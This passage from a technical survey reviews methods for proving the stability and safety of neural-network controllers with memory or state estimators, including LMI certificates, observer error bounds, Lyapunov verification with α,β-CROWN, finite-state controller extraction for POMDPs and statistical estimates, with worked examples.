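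The constraint didn't reduce performance in these tests, but the comparison favours the constrained method. Its projection uses the plant's equations, which the unconstrained method doesn't have. On three of the tasks the projected policy reached its best performance after a single step, which suggests that the plant model and the classical starting point account for much of that performance. The rewards were also mostly simple quadratic penalties, for which a linear controller with memory is often a strong choice, but Gu and colleagues do not compare against one.

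For both pendulums, ρ = 1 means that the certificate proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it settles. At ρ = 0.98, the exponential factor falls to 1 per cent after 228 steps, or about 4.6 seconds for the cart-pole and the car, which run at 50 steps per second.

### The lane-keeping controller

The car has to follow the edge of a lane. The controller reads the car's distance from the edge and its angle to the road, and sets the angle of the front wheels. It doesn't read how fast the distance and angle are changing, but its memory lets it infer these rates. The certificate proves, over an unlimited time horizon, that the distance and angle in the linear model both converge to zero from any starting values.

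Gu and colleagues call the car stable without control, but this seems to be a mistake, because in their equations a car that points slightly away from the lane with its wheels straight keeps moving away from it. The car therefore does need a controller to stabilise it. The test assumes a straight road, a fixed forward speed and tyres whose side force is proportional to their slip angle, and none of these assumptions holds on a slippery bend. The certificate also doesn't limit how far the car may swing out before it settles, so it doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

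### Recurrent equilibrium networks

Revay, Wang and Manchester introduced the recurrent equilibrium network (REN) in 2021. In a REN, the outputs of the neurons at one step can depend on one another:

```
w = φ( C ξ + D w + E y )
```

Here ξ is the hidden state and y is the observation. Because w appears on both sides of the equation, the network has to solve for it, which is like passing the signal through infinitely many layers with the same weights. If D is zero, the result is an ordinary recurrent network.

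*Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues, 2022) adapts the projection method to recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs). For activations with bounded slope, such as tanh, its linear matrix inequality (LMI) also guarantees that the equation for w has exactly one solution. If the plant is linear and the hidden state has as many components as the plant state, a change of variables makes the condition convex. Unlike Gu and colleagues' approximation, this excludes no controller that satisfies the original condition.

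On a nonlinear pendulum whose velocity was not observed, a 4-activation REN received slightly more reward than an 8-activation network of the kind Gu and colleagues used. Both had two hidden-state variables. Junnarkar and colleagues did not train an unconstrained policy, so the test doesn't show how much the constraint reduces reward. The guaranteed decay rate was very slow. With ρ = 0.999 and steps of 0.02 seconds, the exponential factor takes 92 seconds to fall to 1 per cent, while the training runs lasted at most 4 seconds.

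The second test replaced the pendulum's equations in the LMI with a small neural network trained to predict its motion. The resulting controller brought the true pendulum upright from all 49 starting points on a grid. But the certificate covers only the learned model, and the reward in this test also encouraged stability, so the successful runs may not be due to the certificate.

Another approach, which Wang and Manchester call Youla-REN, adds a stable REN to a linear controller that already stabilises the plant. Junnarkar and colleagues present their method as an alternative that needs no such base controller and also works with nonlinear plants.

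### Nonlinear plants and large networks

Most of these plants are linear, and four of Gu and colleagues' are linearisations of nonlinear systems. Their method can account for the difference by treating the plant's nonlinear part, or an unknown error in the model, as another block that satisfies a quadratic inequality. The LMI can then cover the plant's approximation error directly, whereas the exact encodings described earlier had no term for it.

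Gu and colleagues added an error block for the nonlinear pendulum, where the difference between the angle x and sin x lies in a narrow sector while x stays within 1.4 radians of upright. Their theorem requires this bound to hold at every angle, so the proof applies only to runs that stay in that range. They did not add an error block for the linearised cart-pole, arm or power grid, so those certificates don't cover the real systems. Wider sectors would cover larger errors, but they make a solution harder to find.

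Gu and colleagues estimate that the number of unknowns in the LMI grows with the square of the number of hidden units and activations, and that solving time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. Doubling the hidden units and activations would therefore multiply the solving time by about 64, and going from 16 of each to 256 would multiply it by about 17 million.

They reply that this burden arises only during training, and their own runs finished within tens of minutes on a 36-core machine. They also expect many large problems to have a simpler underlying structure, but they did not test this. A more concrete advantage is that the LMI is not limited to a finite time horizon. The power-grid certificate covers an augmented state of 40 variables for all time, whereas the exact proofs for the lunar lander covered only ten steps.

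### When a trained network has no certificate

If the solver finds no solution, the loop may still be stable, because the sector inequality allows many functions besides tanh and a quadratic V may be too simple to prove stability. Gu and colleagues suggest adding inequalities that use the activation's slope as well as its sector. The sum-of-squares methods that Detailleur and colleagues (2025) improve can search for higher-degree polynomials. The regional conditions help when the loop is stable only near its target.

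Some trained policies do not fit the equations. The methods of Gu et al. and Junnarkar et al. require activations that output zero for a zero input, and their controllers have no biases. A policy with biases needs a change of coordinates around its equilibrium, which also changes the sectors. An LSTM or GRU policy would need new inequalities for the products in its gating. Training a simpler network under the constraint avoids these problems, but it doesn't help with a policy that is already deployed.

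### Stable but unsafe

A stable loop can still hit an obstacle on the way to its target. In the tanh loop, the starting point x = 1, m = −1 lies on the ellipse V = 2.5, so the regional certificate proves that the loop settles from there. But on the first step the position moves to 1.38, which exceeds the limit of 1.2 from the earlier example.

The certificate proves safety if the whole ellipsoid lies inside the safe set. For the tanh loop, no position in the ellipse V ≤ 0.25 is beyond 0.71. This approach can verify limits on a pendulum's angle, but it can't verify that a drone avoids a pillar on the straight line between its start and target, because every ellipsoid that contains both points also contains part of the pillar.

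Reachable sets can handle the part of the flight near the pillar. Zhang and Xu describe stability as the main focus of recent research on recurrent networks as dynamical systems and reachability as a separate line of work, but the two can be combined. A verifier could compute reachable sets until the drone has passed the pillar and every reachable pair of plant state and memory lies inside a certified ellipsoid that is clear of obstacles. The ellipsoid would then cover all later steps. Both calculations would have to use the same plant model and bound on its error, and the ellipsoid would have to be large enough for the drone to reach it within the few steps that current reachability tools can handle.

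## Controllers that act on a state estimate

When a feedforward network acts on the estimate from a filter or observer, the loop's memory is that estimate, which should equal the plant's state. The proof can therefore work with the estimation error, the difference between the estimate and the true state.

For a linear plant, the loop is

```
x_{t+1} = A x_t + B N(x̂_t) + w_t                    plant
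y_t     = C x_t + v_t                               measurement
x̂_{t+1} = A x̂_t + B N(x̂_t) + L (y_t − C x̂_t)        observer
```

where x̂ is the estimate, w a disturbance, v the sensor noise and L the observer's gain. Writing e = x − x̂ and subtracting the third equation from the first gives

```
x_{t+1} = A x_t + B N(x_t − e_t) + w_t
e_{t+1} = (A − L C) e_t + w_t − L v_t
```

The action cancels from the second equation, so an analyst can bound the estimation error without knowing anything about the network, and the bound still holds after the network is retrained.

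With that bound, the first equation describes a memoryless policy whose input is slightly wrong. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) lists imperfect state estimates among the uncertainties that a verifier can represent as a set of possible network inputs. Verifying the loop this way takes the least computation, because the verifier does not have to track the observer's state.

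### A worked example

Take a plant with one state, which moves 20 per cent further from zero at every step if nothing pushes it back:

```
x_{t+1} = 1.2 x_t + u_t + w_t        |w_t| ≤ 0.01
y_t     = x_t + v_t                  |v_t| ≤ 0.1
```

With an observer gain of 0.9, the error follows

```
e_{t+1} = 0.3 e_t + w_t − 0.9 v_t
```

The last two terms add at most 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.1. If the error is at most E now, it is at most 0.3E + 0.1 at the next step. These two bounds are equal at E = 0.1/0.7 = 0.143, so an error that starts within 0.143 stays there. If the observer starts with an error of up to 1, the bound falls to 0.4, 0.22, 0.166 and 0.150 over the first four steps.

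Let the controller be a network with two ReLU neurons, which pushes back by 1.6 times the estimate, up to a maximum force of 1:

```
u = 1 − ReLU(1.6 x̂ + 1) + ReLU(1.6 x̂ − 1)
```

A memoryless tool now has to combine every position in the current set with every error between −0.143 and 0.143. If the position starts between −1 and 1, its magnitude is at most 0.431 after one step, 0.411 after two and 0.403 after three, and the bound approaches 0.398. The position is therefore back inside the starting interval after one step, so that interval is an invariant and the proof covers any number of steps. The same check works for any starting interval within 4.95 of zero. Beyond that, the maximum force cannot offset both the plant's growth and the disturbance.

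### What the error bound leaves out

This calculation allows the error to take any value between −0.143 and 0.143 at each step, regardless of its previous value. The controller overshoots, so the worst case for the position is an error that alternates between 0.143 and −0.143. The real error can't do this, because the lowest value it can reach in one step from 0.143 is 0.3 × 0.143 − 0.1 = −0.057. An exact calculation that keeps both equations together shows that the position eventually stays within 0.208, about half the memoryless bound.

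How much the reduction loses depends on the controller. If the control input were exactly the negative of the estimate, the loop would not overshoot, and the worst estimation error would be constant. A biased sensor can produce such an error, so both calculations would give 0.191 and the reduction would lose nothing.

If a proof fails because of this looseness, the analyst can keep the error as a variable and propagate it with the position, for instance in a star set, which doubles the number of state variables.

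### Observers for nonlinear plants

For a nonlinear plant, the action no longer cancels out of the estimation error. The next error depends on the difference between the plant's response to the true state and the model's response to the estimate. This difference can vary with both the state and the action, so the analyst needs a bound on it that holds throughout the region where the loop operates.

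*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (2025) trains a plant model, an observer and a certificate of incremental input-to-state stability together. The certificate's network architecture enforces its decrease condition, which gives an explicit bound on the observer's estimation error in terms of the disturbances. If a controller's safety certificate tolerates an error of that size, it remains valid when the controller acts on the estimate. Because the plant model is learned from data, the proof also needs an assumption about the model's accuracy.

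*Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026) certifies a neural observer with a linear matrix inequality. The observer is first trained so that a Lyapunov function decreases at sampled states, then refined until the inequality holds. The paper reuses the projection step of Gu and colleagues and describes how to extend the procedure to their recurrent controllers.

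### One certificate for plant and observer

An alternative is to train the controller and observer together and certify them as one system. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) did this for nonlinear plants in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*. They describe their controllers as the first formally verified neural controllers of this kind to act on measurements rather than the full state.

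Their observer has the same structure as the linear one above, but a small network replaces the gain L. The observer predicts the next state with the plant's equations and adds a correction that depends on the estimate and on the difference between actual and predicted measurements. By construction, the correction is zero when that difference is zero. The controller receives the raw measurement as well as the estimate, so it can react differently to two plant states that produced the same estimate.

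Yang and colleagues join the plant state and the error into one vector ξ and look for a Lyapunov function V(ξ). They choose a box 𝓑 around the target, a level ρ and a decay rate κ, and require that for every ξ in 𝓑

```
V(ξ) ≥ ρ,   or
V(ξ_next) ≤ (1 − κ) V(ξ)  and  ξ_next is in 𝓑
```

The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ. From any point in it, the next step stays in the box and lowers V, so the loop never leaves the region and eventually settles at the target. The condition does not apply to points where V is at least ρ.

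Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout the box and then certified only the largest level set of V that fitted inside. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a two-dimensional state shrinks by 10 per cent per step and V is the squared distance from zero. On a square box of side 2, the older approach certifies a disc of area 3.14, while theirs certifies the whole square, of area 4. The difference was decisive for their quadrotor, because a search always found violations of the older condition during training.

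The one-state example also has a joint certificate if there is no noise or disturbance. Take

```
V = x² + 10 e²
```

As long as the controller is below its maximum force, every step reduces V to less than half its previous value. This holds throughout the region V ≤ 0.35. The region allows positions up to 0.59 when the estimate is exact, and errors up to 0.187 when the position is zero. A separate bound on the error can't represent this trade-off between position and error.

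### Checking the condition by splitting the box

Yang and colleagues check the condition with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines linear bound propagation with splitting. It treats the plant, sensor, observer, controller and V as one function of ξ and bounds that function over the box. If the bounds don't prove the condition, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and repeats the check on each, processing many at a time on a graphics processor. The method handles sines, products and clamped sensor readings directly, so it avoids the piecewise-linear plant approximations used in the exact encodings.

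Yang and colleagues tested two control loops. In the first, the controller must keep a pendulum upright while receiving only its angle. In the second, it must hold the height of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, using simulated lidar readings of the distance to the ground along several rays. The controllers and observers have two or three hidden layers of 8 units each.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, later repeated both tests with a training method called CT-BaB. Yang and colleagues train on individual states that violate the condition, which removes most violations but does not tighten the verifier's bounds. CT-BaB instead trains on the bounds. It divides the region into small boxes, penalises every box whose bound fails, splits the difficult ones and passes the boxes to the verifier as a starting point.

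| | Pendulum | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Plant state and error, dimensions | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
| Training, Yang and colleagues | 7.3 min | 7.5 min |
| Verification, Yang and colleagues | 94 s | 8.9 h |
| Certified volume, Yang and colleagues | 6.26 | 0.0000000067 |
| Training, CT-BaB | 11.8 min | 2.0 h |
| Verification, CT-BaB | 5.3 s | 0.8 h |
| Certified volume, CT-BaB | 12.23 | 0.0000011 |

CT-BaB moves much of the work from verification into training. Its total time was longer on the pendulum, but on the quadrotor it was 2.8 hours instead of 9. Without the boxes passed on from training, the quadrotor verification had not finished after 12 hours.

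### How large the certified regions are

Shi and colleagues report that their quadrotor region is 164 times larger than the earlier one, which in eight dimensions means about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. The region fills about 0.1 per cent of the box, and the earlier one about 0.0007 per cent. These percentages are low partly because of the number of dimensions, since even an ellipsoid that touches every side of an eight-dimensional box fills only 1.6 per cent of it.

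The box is small, covering heights within 0.1 metres of the target, vertical speeds up to 0.2 metres per second, tilts up to 36 degrees, and errors in the height estimate of up to 5 centimetres. The model leaves out horizontal position, so the certificate does not show that the quadrotor stays over one spot. One paper describes a sensor with six lidar rays and the other a sensor with four, so their results may not be strictly comparable.

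The pendulum volumes probably come from an easier test than the one described. Shi and colleagues state a torque limit of one third of the pendulum's maximum gravity torque, which can't hold the pendulum still more than 19.5 degrees from upright. But the CT-BaB region fills about half of a box that extends to 126 degrees. Yang and colleagues used that box in a separate test with four times as much torque. Their box for the lower limit has a volume of 2.5, which is too small to contain a region with a volume of 6.26.

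The number of dimensions is the main obstacle to verifying larger plants. CT-BaB's final verification processed about 134,000 boxes for the pendulum and 2.7 billion for the quadrotor, at nearly a million per second. A drone model with 12 state variables would need 24 dimensions with its observer, and halving each range once would produce about 17 million boxes. The same condition applies to a recurrent policy if ξ contains the hidden state, but the hidden state usually adds more dimensions than an observer does.

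Other papers using this kind of certificate often give the controller the full state, as in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026). Their methods still face limits on dimension. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports much larger certified regions than its baselines, but its method could formally verify systems of at most six dimensions.

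### Adding noise to the certificate

Yang and colleagues assume that only the starting state and starting estimate are uncertain. Their setup has no sensor noise or disturbance, and the observer contains the exact plant equations, so once its estimate is correct, it stays correct.

A certificate proved under these assumptions can fail when there is noise. In the one-state example, the point x = −0.35, e = 0.15 lies inside the certified region V ≤ 0.35. With the disturbance and noise limits used earlier, the next step can lead to x = 0.39, e = 0.145, where V is 0.362, which is outside that region. The separate error bound shows that the state still stays bounded.

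Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give a condition for bounded disturbances. It allows V to rise by a limited amount at each step:

```
V(ξ_next) ≤ (1 − κ) V(ξ) + ν
```

If V is at most ρ now, it is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν at the next step, which is no more than ρ when ν/κ ≤ ρ. The loop then never leaves the region, provided the next state also stays in the box. The error bound in the worked example follows from this rule with V = |e|, κ = 0.7 and ν = 0.1, so ν/κ ≈ 0.143. Such a certificate proves that the loop stays near its target, but not that it settles there exactly.

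The verifier must check this condition for every disturbance as well as every state. For the quadrotor, adding noise on six lidar rays and a disturbance on each of the four state variables would raise the number of inputs from 8 to 18. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes both training and verification as significantly more demanding with disturbances, even though it gives the controller the full state. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) also uses α,β-CROWN to check that a loop stays in its region under disturbances and that their effect on its performance stays within a limit.

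### Kalman filters and Gaussian noise

A Kalman filter usually assumes Gaussian noise, which is unbounded. If the sensor noise in the worked example is Gaussian and the limit of 0.1 is three standard deviations, about one reading in 370 exceeds the limit, or one every few seconds at 100 readings per second. Doubling the limit to six standard deviations reduces this to about one reading every two months, but raises the error bound from 0.143 to 0.271. The guarantee holds only while no reading exceeds the limit, and these rates are correct only if the noise is Gaussian even far from its mean.

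A filter that is better on average can be worse for this kind of proof. If the disturbance and noise are Gaussian with standard deviations in the ratio 1 to 10, the steady Kalman gain for this plant is about 0.38, and it gives a typical error 28 per cent smaller than the gain of 0.9 does. But under the original hard limits, its worst-case error is 0.263, compared with 0.143 for the gain of 0.9. The lower gain corrects errors more slowly, so the effect of a constant sensor bias has more time to build up.

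An extended Kalman filter recomputes its gain as it runs, so the factor that multiplies the error changes too. If the gain in the one-state example could take any value between 0.4 and 1.2, the error would stay within 0.25. If the gain could fall to 0.2, the old error would no longer shrink, and no such bound would exist. Proving a lower limit on the gain requires information about the estimates the filter will produce, and those estimates depend on the closed loop being verified.

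With several state variables, it isn't enough for each gain to be stable by itself. For example, the matrices

```
M₁ = [0 2]        M₂ = [0 0]
     [0 0]             [2 0]
```

each reduce any error to zero in two steps when used alone. If the filter alternates between them, an error can grow fourfold every two steps. The analyst needs one Lyapunov function that works for every gain the filter can use, or has to include the filter's covariance matrix in ξ. For a plant with 12 state variables, that gives 12 + 12 + 78 = 102 dimensions, far beyond the eight-dimensional quadrotor.

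### Wrong models, delays and learned perception

An observer with a wrong plant model has an error that depends on the plant's state. If the observer in the worked example uses a growth factor of 1.1 instead of 1.2, its error follows

```
e_{t+1} = 0.2 e_t + 0.1 x_t + w_t − 0.9 v_t
```

When the estimator's model doesn't match the real system, the analyst needs a limit on the position to bound the estimation error, and a limit on the error to bound the position. The analyst can still prove both limits together. If the position is within 0.49 and the error within 0.19, both remain so at the next step, and therefore at every later step. A larger mismatch may leave no such pair of limits, so the analyst must know how wrong the model can be.

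When measurements are delayed, the observer must project an old estimate forward. With a known delay of three steps, the plant's dynamics multiply the error by 1.2 at each step and disturbances add to it, so the bound rises from 0.143 to 0.283. The observer must also store the actions sent since the measurement, which adds a register to the augmented state if the proof treats the whole system jointly. If the observer does not account for the delay, the plant's motion during it acts as additional measurement error.

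Learned perception makes it hard to bound v. A network that estimates position from camera images may be accurate in most scenes and badly wrong in a few. With a gain of 0.9, one reading that is wrong by 5 metres shifts the next estimate by 4.5 metres. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because a formula gives their lidar readings exactly from height and tilt. They name images and point clouds as future work, and Everett lists realistic camera and lidar data among the open issues. A bound estimated from test images would cover other images only under an assumption about how similar the two sets are.

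## Finite-state models and statistical estimates

If the plant and the policy's memory can each take only finitely many values, a verifier can list every combination of plant state and memory value, and needs no bounds on neurons or gates. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) makes the memory of recurrent policies finite by sorting their hidden states into a small number of groups.

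The plant is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model with finitely many states, known transition probabilities, and observations that can be the same in several states. Each group of the recurrent network's hidden states becomes a memory node of a finite-state controller, which consists of two tables. One gives the probability of each action for each node and observation, and the other gives the next node.

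In their example, the plant starts in one of three states with equal probability, and all three produce the observation "blue". A controller with one node that always chooses "up" reaches the goal with probability 1/3. A controller with two nodes can alternate between "up" and "down", which meets the required probability of 0.9.

### Extracting and checking the controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021), in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe the procedure in more detail:

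1. Train an LSTM on example runs. A planner that sees the full plant state generates the runs, and the LSTM learns to choose the same actions from observations alone.
2. Insert a bottleneck that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^B codes.
3. Run the modified network on the POMDP and record each code, action, observation and next code. Every code that occurs becomes a memory node, and the records fill the table of next nodes.
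4. Combine the controller with the POMDP, which gives a Markov chain over pairs (s, n) of plant state and memory node.
5. Use a model checker to compute the probability that this chain meets the requirement.

For the probability p of reaching a goal, the model checker solves one linear equation per pair:

```
p(s, n) = Σ P(s', n' | s, n) · p(s', n')
```

where p is 1 at the goal and 0 wherever the goal is out of reach. The equations cover runs of any length, although the survey by Marzari and colleagues classes the method as one that checks single steps.

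If the controller fails, the model checker identifies the pairs responsible. The procedure then measures how random the controller's choices are at those pairs. Nearly random choices suggest too little training, so the procedure generates new runs that start there. If the choices have little randomness but are wrong, the procedure increases B to allow more memory. The one-node controller above makes its choices with no randomness and fails from two of the three starting states, so the procedure gives it a second node.

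Carr and colleagues tested this method on an agent that must cross a square grid to a target without hitting fixed obstacles or a randomly moving one. On a 4×4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92 and took 160 seconds to produce. An existing solver, PRISM-POMDP, reached 0.93 in 1,035 seconds but ran out of memory on the 5×5 grid. The largest grid the extraction method handled was 30×30, where it took 17 hours to produce a controller that succeeded with probability 0.97. The paper lists about 4 million states for this grid, but its formula gives 30⁴ = 810,000 for the plant, so the larger number may include some of the controller's memory.

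Model checking takes little time on small problems. On the 5×5 grid, it took 2 of the 312 seconds, while training took two thirds of the time. Adding memory nodes beyond six to eight helped little.

The 2020 paper describes its controllers as within 2 per cent of the optimum, but this is true of only some of its results. On the 5×5 version of another grid task, the expected cost was 5.91, 9 per cent higher than the 5.42 a solver had found. A verified success probability of 0.97 still leaves a 0.03 probability of failure, so the calculation, though exact, doesn't prove that the agent never collides.

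### The proof covers the extracted controller

Rounding the hidden state changes the policy, and Carr and colleagues state that their guarantees do not directly carry over to the original network. For example, the counter policy from the discussion of unlimited time does nothing for ten steps and then starts to push. If the recorded runs last ten steps, extraction can produce a controller with a single memory node whose action is always zero. A model checker would correctly prove that this controller never moves the plant, even though the original network moves it at step 11.

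A limit on how often the extracted controller and the network disagree would let engineers use the proof about the extracted controller to bound the network's risk of collision. For example, if the two chose different actions with probability 0.01 after any history, their chances of a collision over 20 steps could differ by up to 18 percentage points, since 1 − 0.99²⁰ is about 0.18. Carr and colleagues give no such limit. An engineer can instead deploy the extracted controller, to which the proof applies as far as the plant model is accurate.

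The value of this trade depends on how much performance the extraction loses. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on larger problems. They trained LSTM policies by reinforcement learning and compared two ways of extracting a controller. Alergia, an older algorithm, merges histories that lead to statistically similar policy behavior. Their new method, SIG, trains a second network with a fixed number of memory nodes to imitate the policy. Higher values are better in every row of the table.

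| Problem | Plant states | Network, simulated | Alergia, verified | SIG, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| Communication network | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| Interception | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Evasion | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The SIG controllers have only three memory nodes, and training and extraction together took about half an hour on a laptop processor. The simulated values are estimates from 512 runs per policy, so the smallest differences may be noise.

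The loss is larger when one controller has to work on many variants of a plant. On an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the gap between the network and the extracted controller widened as the network improved. The gap disappeared when Hudák and colleagues repeated the extraction with continuous memory instead of nodes, so the finite memory was the cause. This suggests that extraction works worst for the policies that rely most on their hidden state.

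Marzari and Marchesini object that such methods scale exponentially with the size of the hidden state. This objection seems too harsh, because the exponent in 3^B is the size of the bottleneck, which the user chooses, and only codes that occur become nodes. The controllers in the 2020 paper had between 2 and 16 nodes.

The need for a finite plant model is a more serious limit. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, a 2019 predecessor of the method, lists continuous state spaces as future work. An engineer could divide each variable's range into intervals, but ten intervals for each of 12 variables give 10¹² plant states, and Carr and colleagues say model checkers can handle billions. The transition probabilities would also need error bounds, because states within the same cell behave differently. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023)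 points out that even for finite plants, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable controller exists, so a failed search does not show that there isn't one.

### Estimating the share of unsafe memories

Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, analyzes the original network but doesn't give certain results. It estimates the share of feasible hidden states that lead to a bad action in a given plant state. The filtered collision rates in the grid experiments described earlier came from this method.

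They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof starts from a logical formula over n true-or-false variables. One can divide the hidden space into 2ⁿ equal cells, one for each assignment of the variables, and build a network that acts badly in a region of fixed size inside every cell whose assignment makes the formula true. The total volume of bad hidden states then gives the number of such assignments, and counting these is known to be #P-hard. The proof needs only one time step. The result applies only to exact computation, so it does not rule out estimates.

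RNN-ProVe makes its estimate in four stages:

1. Record pairs of plant state and hidden state while the policy trains.
2. Train a classifier to recognise which hidden states are feasible in a given plant state.
3. Draw hidden states at random from the whole hidden space and keep those that the classifier accepts.
4. Run the policy on each accepted hidden state and compute the fraction of bad actions.

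The error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent samples with values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough to take

```
N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

Marzari and Marchesini work through an example with a total error of 5 percentage points and 99.9 per cent confidence. They allot 1 point to the classifier's measured error, 2 to uncertainty in that measurement and 2 to sampling the policy. Splitting the 0.1 per cent chance of failure equally gives δ = 0.0005 for each of the two sets of samples, so each set needs ln(4000)/(2·0.02²), or about 10,368 samples. The paper prints ln(2000), which would give 9,501, but its stated result of 10,362 is close to the correct one. Only accepted hidden states count towards the policy's 10,368 samples. If about 13 per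 cent are accepted, as on the 4×4 grid below, reaching that number takes about 81,000 draws.

The policies in the tests use GRU layers with 4 to 32 units. In the box-pushing tasks, two agents must push a box together, and the estimate is for the worse of the two. All estimates below use a million draws and 99 per cent confidence.

| Task | GRU units | All hidden states | Accepted hidden states | Stated error | Baseline time |
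|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.0 | 223 s |
| 8×8 grid | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 | 1,050 s |
| 16×16 grid | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 | over 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | – | 1.18% | ±1.76 | – |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | – | 1.73% | ±2.12 | – |

The baseline computes the same share with linear bounds adapted from POPQORN. On the two smaller grids it gave 1.44 and 13.01 per cent, close to RNN-ProVe's estimates. RNN-ProVe took less than 0.05 seconds in every test, but this can't include training the classifier.

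In the last three rows, the stated error is larger than the estimate. The result for the 16×16 grid is consistent with any rate of bad actions from zero to 3.4 per cent. More draws would reduce the error only a little, because the classifier's measured error accounts for 1.64 of the 2.61 points.

### What the error bound covers

The theorem is about the volume of feasible, bad hidden states as a share of the whole hidden space, but the reported figure is a share of the accepted samples. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7 per cent of the draws, and 1.42 per cent of those led to a bad action, so the share of the whole space is about 0.18 per cent. The reported 1.42 per cent differs from this by more than the stated error of 1 percentage point. On the 8×8 grid, the reported figure is 13.37 per cent, and the share of the whole space is about 1.5 per cent.

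The share of feasible hidden states is the more useful number, and Hoeffding's inequality covers its sampling error. But the allowance for classifier mistakes is too small for this share. If the classifier mislabels 1.64 per cent of the whole hidden space, as it may on the 16×16 grid, and accepts 12.7 per cent of the space, up to 13 per cent of the accepted hidden states could be infeasible. An error of 13 percentage points would make an estimate of 0.79 per cent nearly meaningless. The true error may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't show this.

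Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws, and the draws may not always be independent. In both box-pushing tests, ten times as many draws produced only twice as many accepted samples. With a fixed classifier and independent draws, the number should have grown about tenfold. Marzari and Marchesini do not explain the difference.

It is also unclear what the classifier accepts. With discrete observations, a run of limited length can produce only finitely many hidden states, which together have zero volume. If the samples are drawn from a continuous space, nearly all the accepted ones must therefore be hidden states that only resemble feasible ones, and the policy may act differently on them than on feasible states.

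Missing data is harder to detect. If a kind of history occurs once in 100,000 episodes and training lasts 10,000 episodes, there is a 90 per cent chance that the records contain no examples. In that case, a validation set taken from the same records won't contain any either, so the classifier can reject all such histories and still score 99.97 per cent. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their certificates depend on how well training covers the feasible histories.

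They list two other limits. The method currently requires discrete states, actions and observations, though they suggest dividing continuous spaces into cells or using reachable sets to approximate feasibility. It also requires very many samples to estimate rare failures. They attribute this to the difficulty of the counting problem, but their formula also contributes. To show with 99 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in 100,000, the formula requires about 26 billion accepted samples, even if the classifier is perfect. If no sample fails, a simpler calculation requires only about 460,000, because (1 − 0.00001)^460,517 is about 0.01.

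### Worst-case proofs and probabilities

Marzari and Marchesini argue that exact worst-case verification takes too much computation for recurrent policies and is also poorly suited to them. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a policy that fails for 1 per cent of feasible histories from one that fails for 13 per cent, and infeasible memories can cause false alarms. Their estimates can be more informative. On the 8×8 grid, they show in which cells the policy's safety depends most on its history, which can't be seen from the average reward.

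Computing time is a real obstacle, as the baseline's timeout shows, but #P-hardness is not the best evidence for it, because a safety proof only has to show that there are no bad memories, without counting them. A sufficiently tight over-approximation can show this without identifying the exact feasible set. Worst-case methods can also exclude infeasible memories, since exact encodings such as those of Hosseini and colleagues consider only memories that the modelled loop can produce.

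Marzari, Marchesini and Ezio Bartocci also make a good argument for sound proofs in their survey, which is that testing alone cannot rule out unsafe behaviour under rare conditions. RNN-ProVe can miss the same conditions because it learns feasibility from training runs. Small failure rates also add up, since a controller that makes 50 decisions per second and fails once in a million decisions fails every five and a half hours on average. A probability estimate is also reliable only if the assumed distribution is accurate, and an attacker or a persistent sensor fault can change the actual distribution.

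An estimate therefore can't replace a proof for a requirement that must never fail. Estimates are still useful for comparing policies and finding weak spots in networks that are too large for a proof.

### Sampling whole trajectories

Statistical methods can also test the complete loop, including one with a continuous plant. The simplest method runs the loop many times with randomly drawn starting states and disturbances and counts the failures. If 10,000 independent runs all succeed, the failure probability is below 0.046 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The test runs the policy as an ordinary program, so the number of runs needed doesn't depend on the type or size of the policy's memory.

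Conformal prediction uses such runs to build a reachable set. The analyst first predicts a trajectory for each run, then gives the run a score, for example the largest distance between the predicted and actual states at any step. From n calibration runs, the analyst takes the score with rank

```
⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉
```

counting from the smallest, and draws a tube of that radius around the predicted trajectory. A new run stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − α. The reason is that, if all n + 1 runs come from the same distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. For 100 runs and 90 per cent coverage, the radius is the 91st smallest score. If the tube avoids the unsafe set, the new run is safe with at least the same probability.

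Using the largest distance over the whole run matters because separate 90 per cent intervals for ten steps could each fail on a different tenth of the runs, and then no run would stay inside all ten.

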